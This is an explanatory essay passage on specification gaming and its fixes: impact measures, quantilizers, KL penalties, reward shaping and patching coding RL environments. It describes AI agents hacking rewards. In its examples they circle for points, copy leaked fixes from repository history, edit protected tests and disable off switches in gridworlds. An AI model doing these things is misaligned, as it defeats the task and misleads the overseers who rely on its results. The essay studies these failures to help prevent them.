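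Yudkowsky replied that the disagreement was probably about whether advanced systems would search for the maximum of anything over a rich set of options. He thought they would. Christiano's alternative was an "approval agent", which takes the actions its overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that such an agent would turn out to contain the same kind of search once somebody worked out its design in detail.

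Each could be right about part of this. An agent that looks for the action with the highest predicted approval will find flaws in the prediction if it searches widely enough, and bans on those flaws would have the usual problem. An agent that considers only a few ordinary actions and takes the one its overseer likes best is much less likely to run into this problem. So the amount of searching matters at least as much as whether the objective is explicit. Christiano's forecast of what people will build is less reassuring than his analysis of what they should build, because a developer in a hurry may add one more penalty just to get today's system working.

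### Lists of what is allowed

Arbital recommends allowing only the methods that people have approved, instead of everything they haven't forbidden. In the happiness story, the approved list might contain telling jokes, organising files and taking out rubbish. When the system becomes capable enough to alter people's brains, that method is already excluded because nobody has approved it, whereas a list of bans would allow it until someone objected. If people forget to approve a method, the usual result is that some useful work doesn't get done, rather than the disaster that a missing ban can cause.

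Allowing only listed methods is safer, but it limits what a system can achieve when nobody yet knows the useful method. People want help curing cancer because they can't write down the steps. A list that includes only existing treatments rules out the discovery, while an entry as broad as "do medical research" permits many plans that nobody has examined. Soares mentions a narrower use of the idea, in which a system is confined to subjects that don't include thinking about whether people will shut it down. Such a system might still be able to do plenty of work on proteins, but not a task that required it to understand its operators.

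The entries also need careful boundaries. A maximiser that is allowed to tell jokes could settle on something that barely counts as a joke, just as the smile maximiser settled on the tiniest possible faces. Arbital therefore recommends conservative categories, which include only clear, typical cases.

Permitted actions can also combine into something nobody would permit. A system that may send messages and buy supplies can hire a stranger to do something the system itself is not allowed to do. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents can combine several acceptable steps into a harmful plan. Approving whole plans instead of single steps would catch many of these cases, but a person would then have to read each plan and understand its consequences.

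## Limiting side effects and effort

Bans and approved lists both depend on somebody thinking about particular methods. Mickey's unstated wishes were more general. He wanted the workshop to stay roughly as it was, and he didn't want the broom to take extreme measures. Some repairs try to write these wishes into the broom's program without naming any particular harm. They either penalize the broom for changing things beyond its task or limit how hard it searches for a high score.

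### Fifty kilograms

A crude way to ask for small changes is to cap a physical quantity. In Arbital's version of the cauldron story, the designer foresees the flood and tells the agent not to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. That is enough for the job, since four ten-litre buckets of water weigh 40 kilograms. In another case of the nearest unblocked strategy, the agent uses its allowance to build helpers, which the limit doesn't cover. They build more helpers, and together they flood the workshop.

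The designer could also count whatever the helpers move, but would then have to specify which movements to attribute to the agent. Counting everything that moves as a result of the agent's actions would include the water that runs through the mains when the broom opens a tap, and the lorry that delivers a new bucket. If we follow the consequences far enough, almost everything that happens later is slightly different because the broom crossed the room. Kilograms are also a poor measure of damage, since deleting a file can do harm without moving anything.

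### What to compare the world with

An **impact measure** compares whole situations instead of adding up movements. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of such a measure into two choices: a baseline state to compare the world with, and a way of measuring how far the world has moved from it. At each step the agent receives

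$$r(s_t,a_t)\;-\;\beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* is the difference between them, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. Because the difference is penalized rather than forbidden, the agent can still make changes that the task requires. An agent crossing a room should walk round a vase, since the detour reduces its reward only slightly. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, and a strict rule against irreversible changes would never let it start.

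The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, can give the agent a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a gridworld, a small simulated grid in which an agent moves one square at a time. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state. An agent penalized for any departure from that state therefore takes the sushi off the belt, although it could have reached its goal just as quickly without interfering.

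A second baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to stop him. But this *inaction* baseline causes trouble when the task is to prevent something. In another gridworld, a vase on a moving belt will fall off and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent therefore lifts the vase off, collects the points, and puts it back on the belt to break. Similarly, a broom that earned its point as soon as the cauldron filled could reduce its later penalties by emptying the cauldron.

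The *stepwise inaction* baseline removes this incentive by comparing the actual world with the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Lifting the vase off the belt counts as a change only when the agent does it. After that, the baseline contains an intact vase, so putting it back on the belt would count as a new change.

But when the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole. By the time it falls, it would fall even if the agent skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. The fix is to compare the futures that would follow from the actual state and from the baseline if the agent did nothing from then on.

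The designer also has to define "doing nothing". Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats when its behavior is compared with that baseline. "Keep following the road" would be a better default, but it suits only driving, and other tasks need different defaults. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that these baselines are reference points for measuring impact, not standards of good performance. A low penalty therefore means only that the world is close to how it would have been under the baseline, which could be worse than it was before.

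### Options that disappear

The other choice is how to measure the difference. A simple measure asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state, but this takes its maximum value after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, **relative reachability**, asks how many other states have become harder to reach:

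$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

*S* is the set of all possible states. *R*(*x*; *y*) measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*, on a scale from 0 (it never can) to 1 (it is already there). In the simplest version, *R* is 1 for any state the agent can reach with certainty, however long that takes.

Suppose a workshop contains two vases and nothing else that can change. There are four possible states, all reachable while both vases are whole. If the broom breaks one vase, two states remain reachable, and the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, only one remains reachable, and the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

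This is an improvement, though the penalty flattens out quickly. With a hundred vases, the first breakage adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds less than 0.001, so a broom that has already broken ten would receive almost no extra penalty for breaking the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, and learning the weights from human feedback. That would help, but it would bring back some of the work of describing human values that the measure was meant to avoid.

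They tested combinations of baseline and measure, averaging each result over 20 runs. A score of 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour the test was designed to catch. In one gridworld, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. An agent with no penalty took that path and scored 0, as did every agent with the simpler measure. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

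In the other tests, an agent with a badly chosen penalty did worse than one with no penalty, which scored 0.8 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Relative reachability scored 0 in the sushi test when the baseline was the starting state, and most versions of it scored 0 in the vase test under the inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline performed well in both tests.

The researchers also chose β separately for each gridworld, trying values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that gave the best true performance. The results therefore show what a well-tuned penalty can do. A designer who doesn't yet know which side effects to worry about can't tune β this way, because they have no measure of true performance.

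### Preserving the ability to do other things

Working with states is cumbersome because exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of them. A workshop with 20 objects, each in one of two positions, has about a million states and therefore about a trillion pairs. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures an action's impact by its effect on a smaller set of other goals.

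Designers can usually correct an objective after seeing what goes wrong, but this helps only if the damage is repairable. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the correct objective, even though nobody has written that objective down yet. Large side effects tend to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, hampers every job that needs a clean floor. So an agent that stays able to pursue many unrelated goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

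In their method, **attainable utility preservation** (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals *R*<sub>1</sub>, …, *R*<sub>*N*</sub>. For each one, *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could achieve towards that goal if it took action *a* in state *s* and then devoted itself to the goal. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

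$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

*R* is the reward for the actual task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scale(*s*) is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by it keeps the result from depending on the units chosen for those goals.

Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds. The agent has to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to somebody. They also removed one feature of the design at a time to find out which ones mattered.

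| Design | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with the starting state as baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with the inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP that counts only lost abilities | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
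| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The auxiliary goals in these tests were random numbers attached to states, so they contained no information about crates or people. The standard set had 30 goals, but five were enough. This is good evidence that an agent can avoid some side effects without being given a list of them, at least in worlds where most goals depend on the same few squares and objects. Turner and colleagues expect that in larger worlds, which an agent can only partly observe, the designer would need goals related to the task, such as handling vases or using the factory's equipment.

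The off switch shows why AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can achieve nothing after it is shut down, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it can do. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. Even the full version of AUP leaves the switch alone only because its planner looks nine steps ahead. A simpler version, which learned by trial and error and compared only the next step, disabled the switch.

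### What a small footprint costs

In these gridworlds, an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the agent can't pursue any of the auxiliary goals afterward, so finishing the task incurs the maximum penalty. With a task reward of 1, finishing is worth 1 − λ, or 0.33 at the researchers' setting of λ = 0.67. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works well if the useful plan has less measured impact than the harmful ones. But if a harmful plan has less measured impact than the useful one and promises at least as much reward, the agent would carry out the harmful plan first as λ falls.

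A more basic problem is that some tasks are valuable because they change a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains as well as losses can make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change. A cure for cancer would alter what millions of people can do, and a measure that penalises good and bad changes alike would penalise most of that effect. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty on negative changes alone, which suits an agent that is supposed to be considerate. But leaving gains out of the penalty caused AUP to fail the off-switch test. A designer who wants to allow the cure but forbid disabling the off-switch has to specify which gains are desirable.

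Helpers also remain a problem. None of the five AUP gridworlds contains anything the agent could build, so these results don't show how it would behave if it could. The formula suggests at least one way an agent could use a helper to avoid the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing two futures at a single later moment misses effects that come after it. Suppose the broom builds a helper that will start flooding the workshop at step ten, and the comparison looks at step nine. The workshop is still dry, and the broom could still switch the helper off, so its ability to pursue other goals has hardly changed. After step nine it only has to do nothing, which never incurs a penalty. Adding up the differences over all later steps would penalize building this helper, if the broom can predict what the helper will do.

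AUP also measures only what the agent itself can achieve. If a helper gathered resources for its own use without changing what the broom could achieve, it would add nothing to the broom's penalty. The designer could include the helper's abilities in the sum, but would first have to define what counts as a helper, much as with the 50-kilogram limit.

### Side effects of language-model agents

According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures apply only to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, because the measures require the states of the world to be observable. An agent with internet access can't observe most of what it might affect, so it can't compare those effects with what would have happened otherwise.

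Newer research uses side-effect penalties without trying to measure change in general. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that do one another favours while working on software, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the share of favours that caused harm in situations designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same seven percentage points. The penalty reduced harm substantially with a modest loss of help, but about a quarter of the favours in the trap situations still did damage. Because it targeted a specific harm, it was closer to a ban enforced by a penalty than to a general request to change little else.

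The same experiments tested two automatic checks that told agents about errors their earlier changes had caused. One listed every file edited in the last round if anything had broken, and the other identified the code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours but do so more safely. This approach tells the agent about its effects instead of penalising it for them, so it depends on the agent using that information well.

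*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes other recent work that adds information about effects to the tools an agent uses. For example, a tool for deleting files could carry a label marking the deletion as permanent. Labels are much easier to write than a measure of impact on the whole world, but someone has to write one for every tool.

The penalty's strength, λ, can be adjusted automatically instead of guessed. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents, raising λ after observed harm and lowering it after safe actions. The method assumes that a harmless default action is always available.

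### Choosing from the best one per cent

An impact measure leaves the search for a high score as thorough as before, so the search can also exploit any flaw in the measure. The other general repair is to weaken the search itself, but making a whole system "not try so hard" is harder than it sounds. In Arbital's example, one of the routines that propose plans to a satisficer is trying to save disk space. If the plan that floods the room takes the fewest bytes to write down, this routine proposes it, and the satisficer accepts it because the cauldron will be full.

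Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that controls what the agent chooses from as well as how it chooses. A **quantilizer** needs an objective and a base distribution, which is a set of possible actions with a probability for each. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces her work, suggests basing the probabilities on how likely a person would be to perform each action. The procedure is short:

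1. Rank the actions in the base distribution by expected score.
2. Keep the best-scoring fraction *q*, measured by probability. With *q* = 0.01, this is the top 1%.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, the agent comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action in that distribution. In between, it tends to choose actions that score better than is typical for the distribution.

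The safety guarantee follows from the last step. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction *q* and scales up what is left by 1/*q*, so no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and let *c*(*a*) be its true cost, which is never negative and which the designer may know nothing about. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a)\;=\;\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[\text{cost}]$$

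Suppose one in a million of a careful person's actions would cause a disaster, and the objective ranks all of those actions at the top. A maximiser would certainly choose one of them, while a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. This limit holds even if nobody has identified the disaster or written a constraint to exclude it.

According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, the optimality result is the most important part of the work. If all we know about the hidden cost is that the base distribution keeps it low on average, no other method gets more reward than a quantilizer under the same limit on worst-case expected cost. This situation is fairly common, because designers often have examples of acceptable behaviour but no complete account of what makes it acceptable.

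A satisficer might build a maximiser, since that is often a good way to satisfice, but it need not be a good way to quantilize. If people almost never respond to a request for a full cauldron by writing a program that maximises the water level, that plan starts with a tiny probability, and a quantilizer can multiply it by at most 1/*q*. The same bound applies to building the helpers that evaded the 50-kilogram limit.

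### What the guarantee leaves to the designer

The bound applies to brilliant ideas as well as disasters. If one in a million human plans would lead to a cure for some disease, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 finds such a plan at most once in ten thousand attempts. Finding one reliably would require a *q* of about one in a million, and an equally rare disaster could then become certain. A quantilizer is therefore best suited to tasks that people can already do quite well, or occasionally do well, and poorly suited to the problems that people most want a superintelligence to solve.

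The designer must also supply the base distribution, and the guarantee depends on that choice. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to think human behaviour is a reasonable source, because a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should remember the mistakes they often make. The guarantee also assumes that whatever the objective leaves out can only make an action worse than its score. Even for ordinary mistakes, the bound can be too loose to help. If a person's actions cause serious damage one time in fifty, a bound of 100 times that rate is above 100% and rules out nothing.

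MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they make repeated decisions. If a disaster takes two unusual steps, and a person would take each step once in a thousand times, the person would cause the disaster once in a million attempts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately with *q* = 0.01 could take each step one time in ten, and would then cause the disaster once in a hundred attempts. That is ten thousand times as often as the person, while the bound for a single decision allows at most a hundred times as often.

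Quantilizing whole plans restores the bound but requires a base distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to agents that make a series of decisions in a changing environment, and shows that computing the resulting policy isn't fundamentally harder than computing an ordinary optimal one. This result doesn't help anyone find a distribution over ten-year plans in which disasters are known to be rare.

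### Penalties for drifting from a starting model

Language models already come with something like a base distribution. After learning from a large body of text, a model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question. Developers then train it further on scores from a **reward model**, a second network that has learned from people's choices which answers they tend to prefer. The reward model is a proxy, and it makes mistakes. To keep the language model away from strange answers that exploit those mistakes, developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which gives the training objective

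$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\hat r(y)\big]-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here π<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* under the starting model, π(*y*) is its probability under the trained one, and *r̂*(*y*) is its predicted score. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so people call this a KL penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e*<sup>*r̂*(*y*)/β</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1.

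To compare this with a quantilizer, suppose there are three possible answers: an ordinary one worth 1, a good one worth 2, and a worthless one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 10, and the starting model gives the worthless answer one time in a million.

| Rule for choosing an answer | Ordinary | Good | Worthless | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
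| Starting model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.10 |
| KL penalty with β = 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.008% | 1.15 |
| KL penalty with β = 1 | 76.3% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 1.22 |
| KL penalty with β = 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 0.04 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 2.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the answers first get slightly better and then become almost entirely worthless. A developer who saw the improvement between β = 2 and β = 1 might well halve β again. The quantilizer does much better here because it limits how much more likely each answer can become. The KL penalty applies only to the average drift, so one answer can still become much more likely if its predicted score is high enough. The example favors the quantilizer, though, since good answers were already common.

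### How over-optimisation looks when somebody measures it

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this rise and fall in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It would have been expensive to ask people about every answer, so they let a large reward model play the part of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large one. One method of optimising was best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. For this method, the change in true score followed a simple curve:

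$$\text{gain}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. The gain is highest at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data postponed the decline. In the reinforcement learning experiments, adding a KL penalty did not improve the true score for a given amount of drift, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. This is discouraging for the penalty as a safeguard, although the result came from one experimental set-up that used a model in place of people.

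Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. Suppose the starting model gives a certain worthless answer once in 10<sup>12</sup> times, and the reward model scores it at a million. If training raises the probability of that answer to one in a thousand, the average score rises by 1,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02. The other 99.9% of the model's answers are much the same as before, so the model is no more useful despite the higher score.

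This depends on how rare large errors are. If their frequency falls exponentially with their size, an answer with an initial probability of one in 10<sup>12</sup> might have a predicted score of about 28. Raising its probability to one in a thousand then adds only 0.028 to the average score, which is close to the penalty for drift when β is 1. Statisticians call errors light-tailed when their frequency falls at least this fast, and heavy-tailed when it falls more slowly. The reward models that Kwa and his co-authors examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, but new sources of reward might not, so developers have reason to check them before relying on the penalty.

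### Stopping each score where it stops being useful

Another repair puts a cap, like the one in the town's budget, on a training reward. Developers often add up several scores for different qualities of an answer, and each score may track human judgement only up to a point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Ted Moskovitz and colleagues looked for the level beyond which more of each score went with worse evaluations. They then trained models under constraints that discouraged them from exceeding those levels. The weights on the scores adjusted automatically during training.

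Capping each component removes the reward for pushing it to an extreme, without restricting how different the model may become in other ways. But a developer can't work out each cap separately, because the useful level of one score depends on how it is correlated with the others. Finding the caps also requires some independent measure of quality. Any quality that no component measures remains unprotected.

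Later work has mostly looked for better ways to decide when to stop optimising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-*n* and related methods, and proves that, under its assumptions, there is at least one "hacking threshold", a point beyond which more optimisation lowers the true reward. In a toy problem with a known true reward, its algorithm located the threshold exactly. Finding it for real answers would still require a trustworthy check on quality that doesn't share the reward model's mistakes.

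*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the reward estimates instead of keeping the choice close to the starting model. It subtracts more from an answer's score when the estimate is more uncertain, so a strange answer needs a higher predicted score to be chosen. This works as long as the measured uncertainty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. However, the method also lowers the scores of excellent answers of an unfamiliar kind, and it doesn't correct wrong estimates that have low measured uncertainty.

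Marklund and colleagues describe KL penalties and early stopping as ways to limit how much an agent learns about its environment. On that view, it is hard to apply these limits without making the agent less useful, because it needs the same knowledge to find a cure as to find a loophole. For example, turning a one-in-a-billion answer into a near certainty adds about 20.7 to the KL divergence, whether the answer is a scientific discovery or a way of fooling the reward model. The developer has to decide how much divergence to allow before knowing which one the training will produce.

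## Correcting the reward of a system in training

A penalty for drifting from the starting model treats all unusual answers alike, so a developer can add it without knowing what will go wrong. Developers who have seen a system learn an unwanted behaviour usually try a more specific repair. They work out which part of the reward encouraged the behaviour, change that part and train the system again. For the broom, this might mean deducting points for each practice run that ends with a wet floor.

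In **reinforcement learning**, where a system is trained with rewards, a new penalty affects only behaviour that occurs during training. If the broom trains in a room with a drain, where the floor never stays wet, it is never penalised for a wet floor and may still flood the first workshop without a drain. A system in training also misses many loopholes that an ideal maximiser would find, so a flawed reward can still produce good behaviour. One kind of correction comes with a proof, but we need experiments to tell how well the others work.

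### A bicycle and a boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A reward for arriving would have taught the agent very little at first, because a beginner falls over too often to arrive more than rarely. In their first experiments they therefore rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, since it collected reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

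Randløv and Alstrøm recognised that their reward encouraged the circling. An equal penalty for riding away from the goal would have removed the agent's gain from circling. They went on to report an agent that could both balance and reach the goal.

Designers commonly give a system extra rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping, because a reward that exactly matches the true aim is often too rare to learn from. According to Booth, Knox and colleagues, experts typically design these substitute rewards by ad hoc trial and error, so patching the reward is a normal part of the work.

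OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

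OpenAI proposed three remedies for the boat but did not report retraining it with any of them. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course. People could evaluate its runs, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. The agent could also play many similar games and infer a common-sense reward from them, but OpenAI warned that if the penalty for leaving the road was small in many of those games, the agent might conclude that it is small everywhere.

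A simpler patch would have been to count each target only once. The boat would then have gained nothing by returning to the lagoon, but it would still have had no reason to cross the finish line after hitting the last target.

### Bonuses that leave the best behaviour unchanged

The bicycle agent could collect its bonus over and over again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that makes this pointless. The designer gives each state *s* of the world a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the bicycle is to the goal. When the agent moves from *s* to the next state *s*′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

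$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount factor γ is a number up to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step the agent waits for it. When γ = 1, the bonus equals the change in potential, so a fall in potential subtracts as much reward as an equal rise adds.

Klassen's (2016) slides on the result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Each step between positions costs 1 point, and the step into the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward between positions, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still costs 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back. If the designer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9, a step forward still earns 2 but a step back costs 4.

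| Route from the first position | Original reward | With 3 points for each step forward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| Forward and back once, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Forward and back a hundred times, then to the goal | −103 | 206 | −94 |

The potential adds 9 points to every route, so the shortest route stays the best. To see why this always happens, add up the bonuses over *n* steps, each discounted for its delay:

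$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^{n}\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the terms for the first and last states remain (a telescoping sum). If γ = 1 and the bicycle ends where it began, these two terms cancel and the circle earns no bonus. If γ is below 1, a single circle can have a small positive or negative total. But as the ride goes on, the last state's term shrinks towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded, which leaves a total bonus of −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>) however the agent rides. Circling therefore can't earn more bonus in the long run than riding straight.

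The expected total from state *s* therefore changes by −Φ(*s*), however the agent behaves. The change is the same for every action there, so the best action stays the best. Nearly optimal behaviour also stays nearly optimal, which matters because training seldom finds the true optimum. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, a designer who adds any other kind of bonus cannot be sure that the best behaviour under the new reward is also the best under the old one.

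Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that the bonus works like a head start. Many learning algorithms estimate how much each action will eventually earn, and they have to start with some guess. An agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates throughout its training as one that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials built into its guesses. The most helpful potential would be the highest total the agent can earn from each state, but a designer who knew those totals would have little need to train the agent. In one test, where the agent's moves across a grid went astray about a fifth of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the totals from the distance to the goal.

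The same proof means that the bonus cannot correct a reward that leaves something out, because the bonus does not change which behaviour scores best. Suppose the broom earns 1 point for a full cauldron, and the designer tries to protect the floor with a potential of −10 for a wet workshop and 0 for a dry one. Flooding the workshop costs the broom 10 points, but every run has to finish in an end state with the same potential, here 0, so the broom gets those points back when the run ends. If the hose floods the workshop but fills the cauldron more reliably than the ladle, the hose still scores better.

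The method suited the bicycle because rewarding arrival at the goal was right and only the bonus was faulty. The boat is harder to classify. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy to going in circles. That description fits if we take winning the race as the original reward. But the agent's actual reward was the game's score, and if the designer had added a potential-based bonus for progress around the course, circling in the lagoon would still have been the best policy. The designer would first have had to make finishing the race the reward.

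Many engineers do without the guarantee. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that can change the best behaviour. Studies that found faster learning with potentials had mostly used grids or other small problems. An engineer who can watch a robot run may reasonably prefer a simpler bonus that works in practice, because a robot that has learned to go in circles is easy to spot.

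### Leaked answers in coding tasks

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two kinds of **reward hacking**, in which a system gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In the first, the reward itself is wrong, as with the boat, and the designer has to change what earns points. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a gap in the training environment lets the system skip the challenge, and the designer has to close the gap. The two kinds overlap because the rewards and the environment together define the task.

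Gaps in the environment are a common problem when developers train language models to write software. A typical task gives the model a repository (a project's collection of files) and a bug report. The model edits the files and earns a reward if they pass a set of automated tests. Developers often build such tasks from real projects whose programmers have already fixed the bug. If any trace of that fix remains in the repository, the model can copy it.

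*Maco-RL* (2026) gives three examples of the model finding existing code during early training and evaluation runs. On one task, the model used a command that shows a project's past and later changes, found the official fix and copied it. On another, it found the missing code in a folder of leftover build files. On a third, it recovered the code from a parallel copy of the project and then repaired the errors the copying had caused. The developers removed the project history that exposed fixes, the leftover build files and the extra copies. They also restored the protected test files before scoring so a model couldn't earn a reward by editing the tests.

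These repairs differ from the bans on drugs in Arbital's happiness story. A penalty for copying the fix would have left the fix in the repository, and the model could have looked for a way of copying it that the penalty didn't cover. Once the developers delete the fix, the model can't find it there, though the repair works only if they find every copy.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining a clean-up of this kind with other safeguards. The developers ran each submission in a separate environment, so that changes a model had made to its own workspace couldn't directly affect the scoring. A second language model then examined the submissions that passed, and those it classified as hacks earned no reward. This check catches some cheating that nobody foresaw, but any hack it misses still earns the full reward. Penalising the visible signs of cheating can therefore favour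 cheating that is harder to detect.

### What happens after a known exploit is closed

The Chinese company Xiaomi checked the repairs it made for its *MiMo-V2.6* models (2026) by attacking them. After cleaning up its coding environments, Xiaomi set a separate "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses. The agent tried known exploits and searched for new ones, and it found many that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up did not cover. They fixed these and reran the agent, repeating the cycle until it could find no successful exploit in any environment.

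This is a good result for patching because the process ended. It also shows how incomplete the first round was, even though experienced developers had designed it after watching real cheating. The stopping point depends on the hack agent's skill. A model that becomes better at searching than the agent may find something the agent missed, just as the system in the happiness story found new options when its programmers added computing power.

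Some exploits do not need a leaked answer, because the tests accept wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how often an attacking model could write a patch that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the correct solution. With one attempt per task, the model succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, and on 9 of 112 and 2 of 62 from two others, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.1. Wrong solutions were rarer among the public leaderboard results checked, at 12 of 1,344 for DeepSWE and 4 of 142 for Terminal-Bench 2. A task can therefore be exploitable even if few models exploit it, but training on that task would reward any model that did.

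The audit's repair is to add tests, each of which must pass the correct solution and fail the exploit. This requirement is sensible because it prevents the new tests from rejecting honest solutions, but it guarantees only that this one exploit no longer works. Suppose a program is meant to recognise prime numbers and is tested on 7 and 8. A program that labels every odd number prime passes. Adding 9 to the tests catches it, but a program that labels every odd number except 9 prime would still pass. Testing thousands of numbers, chosen afresh each time, would catch the whole family of such tricks.

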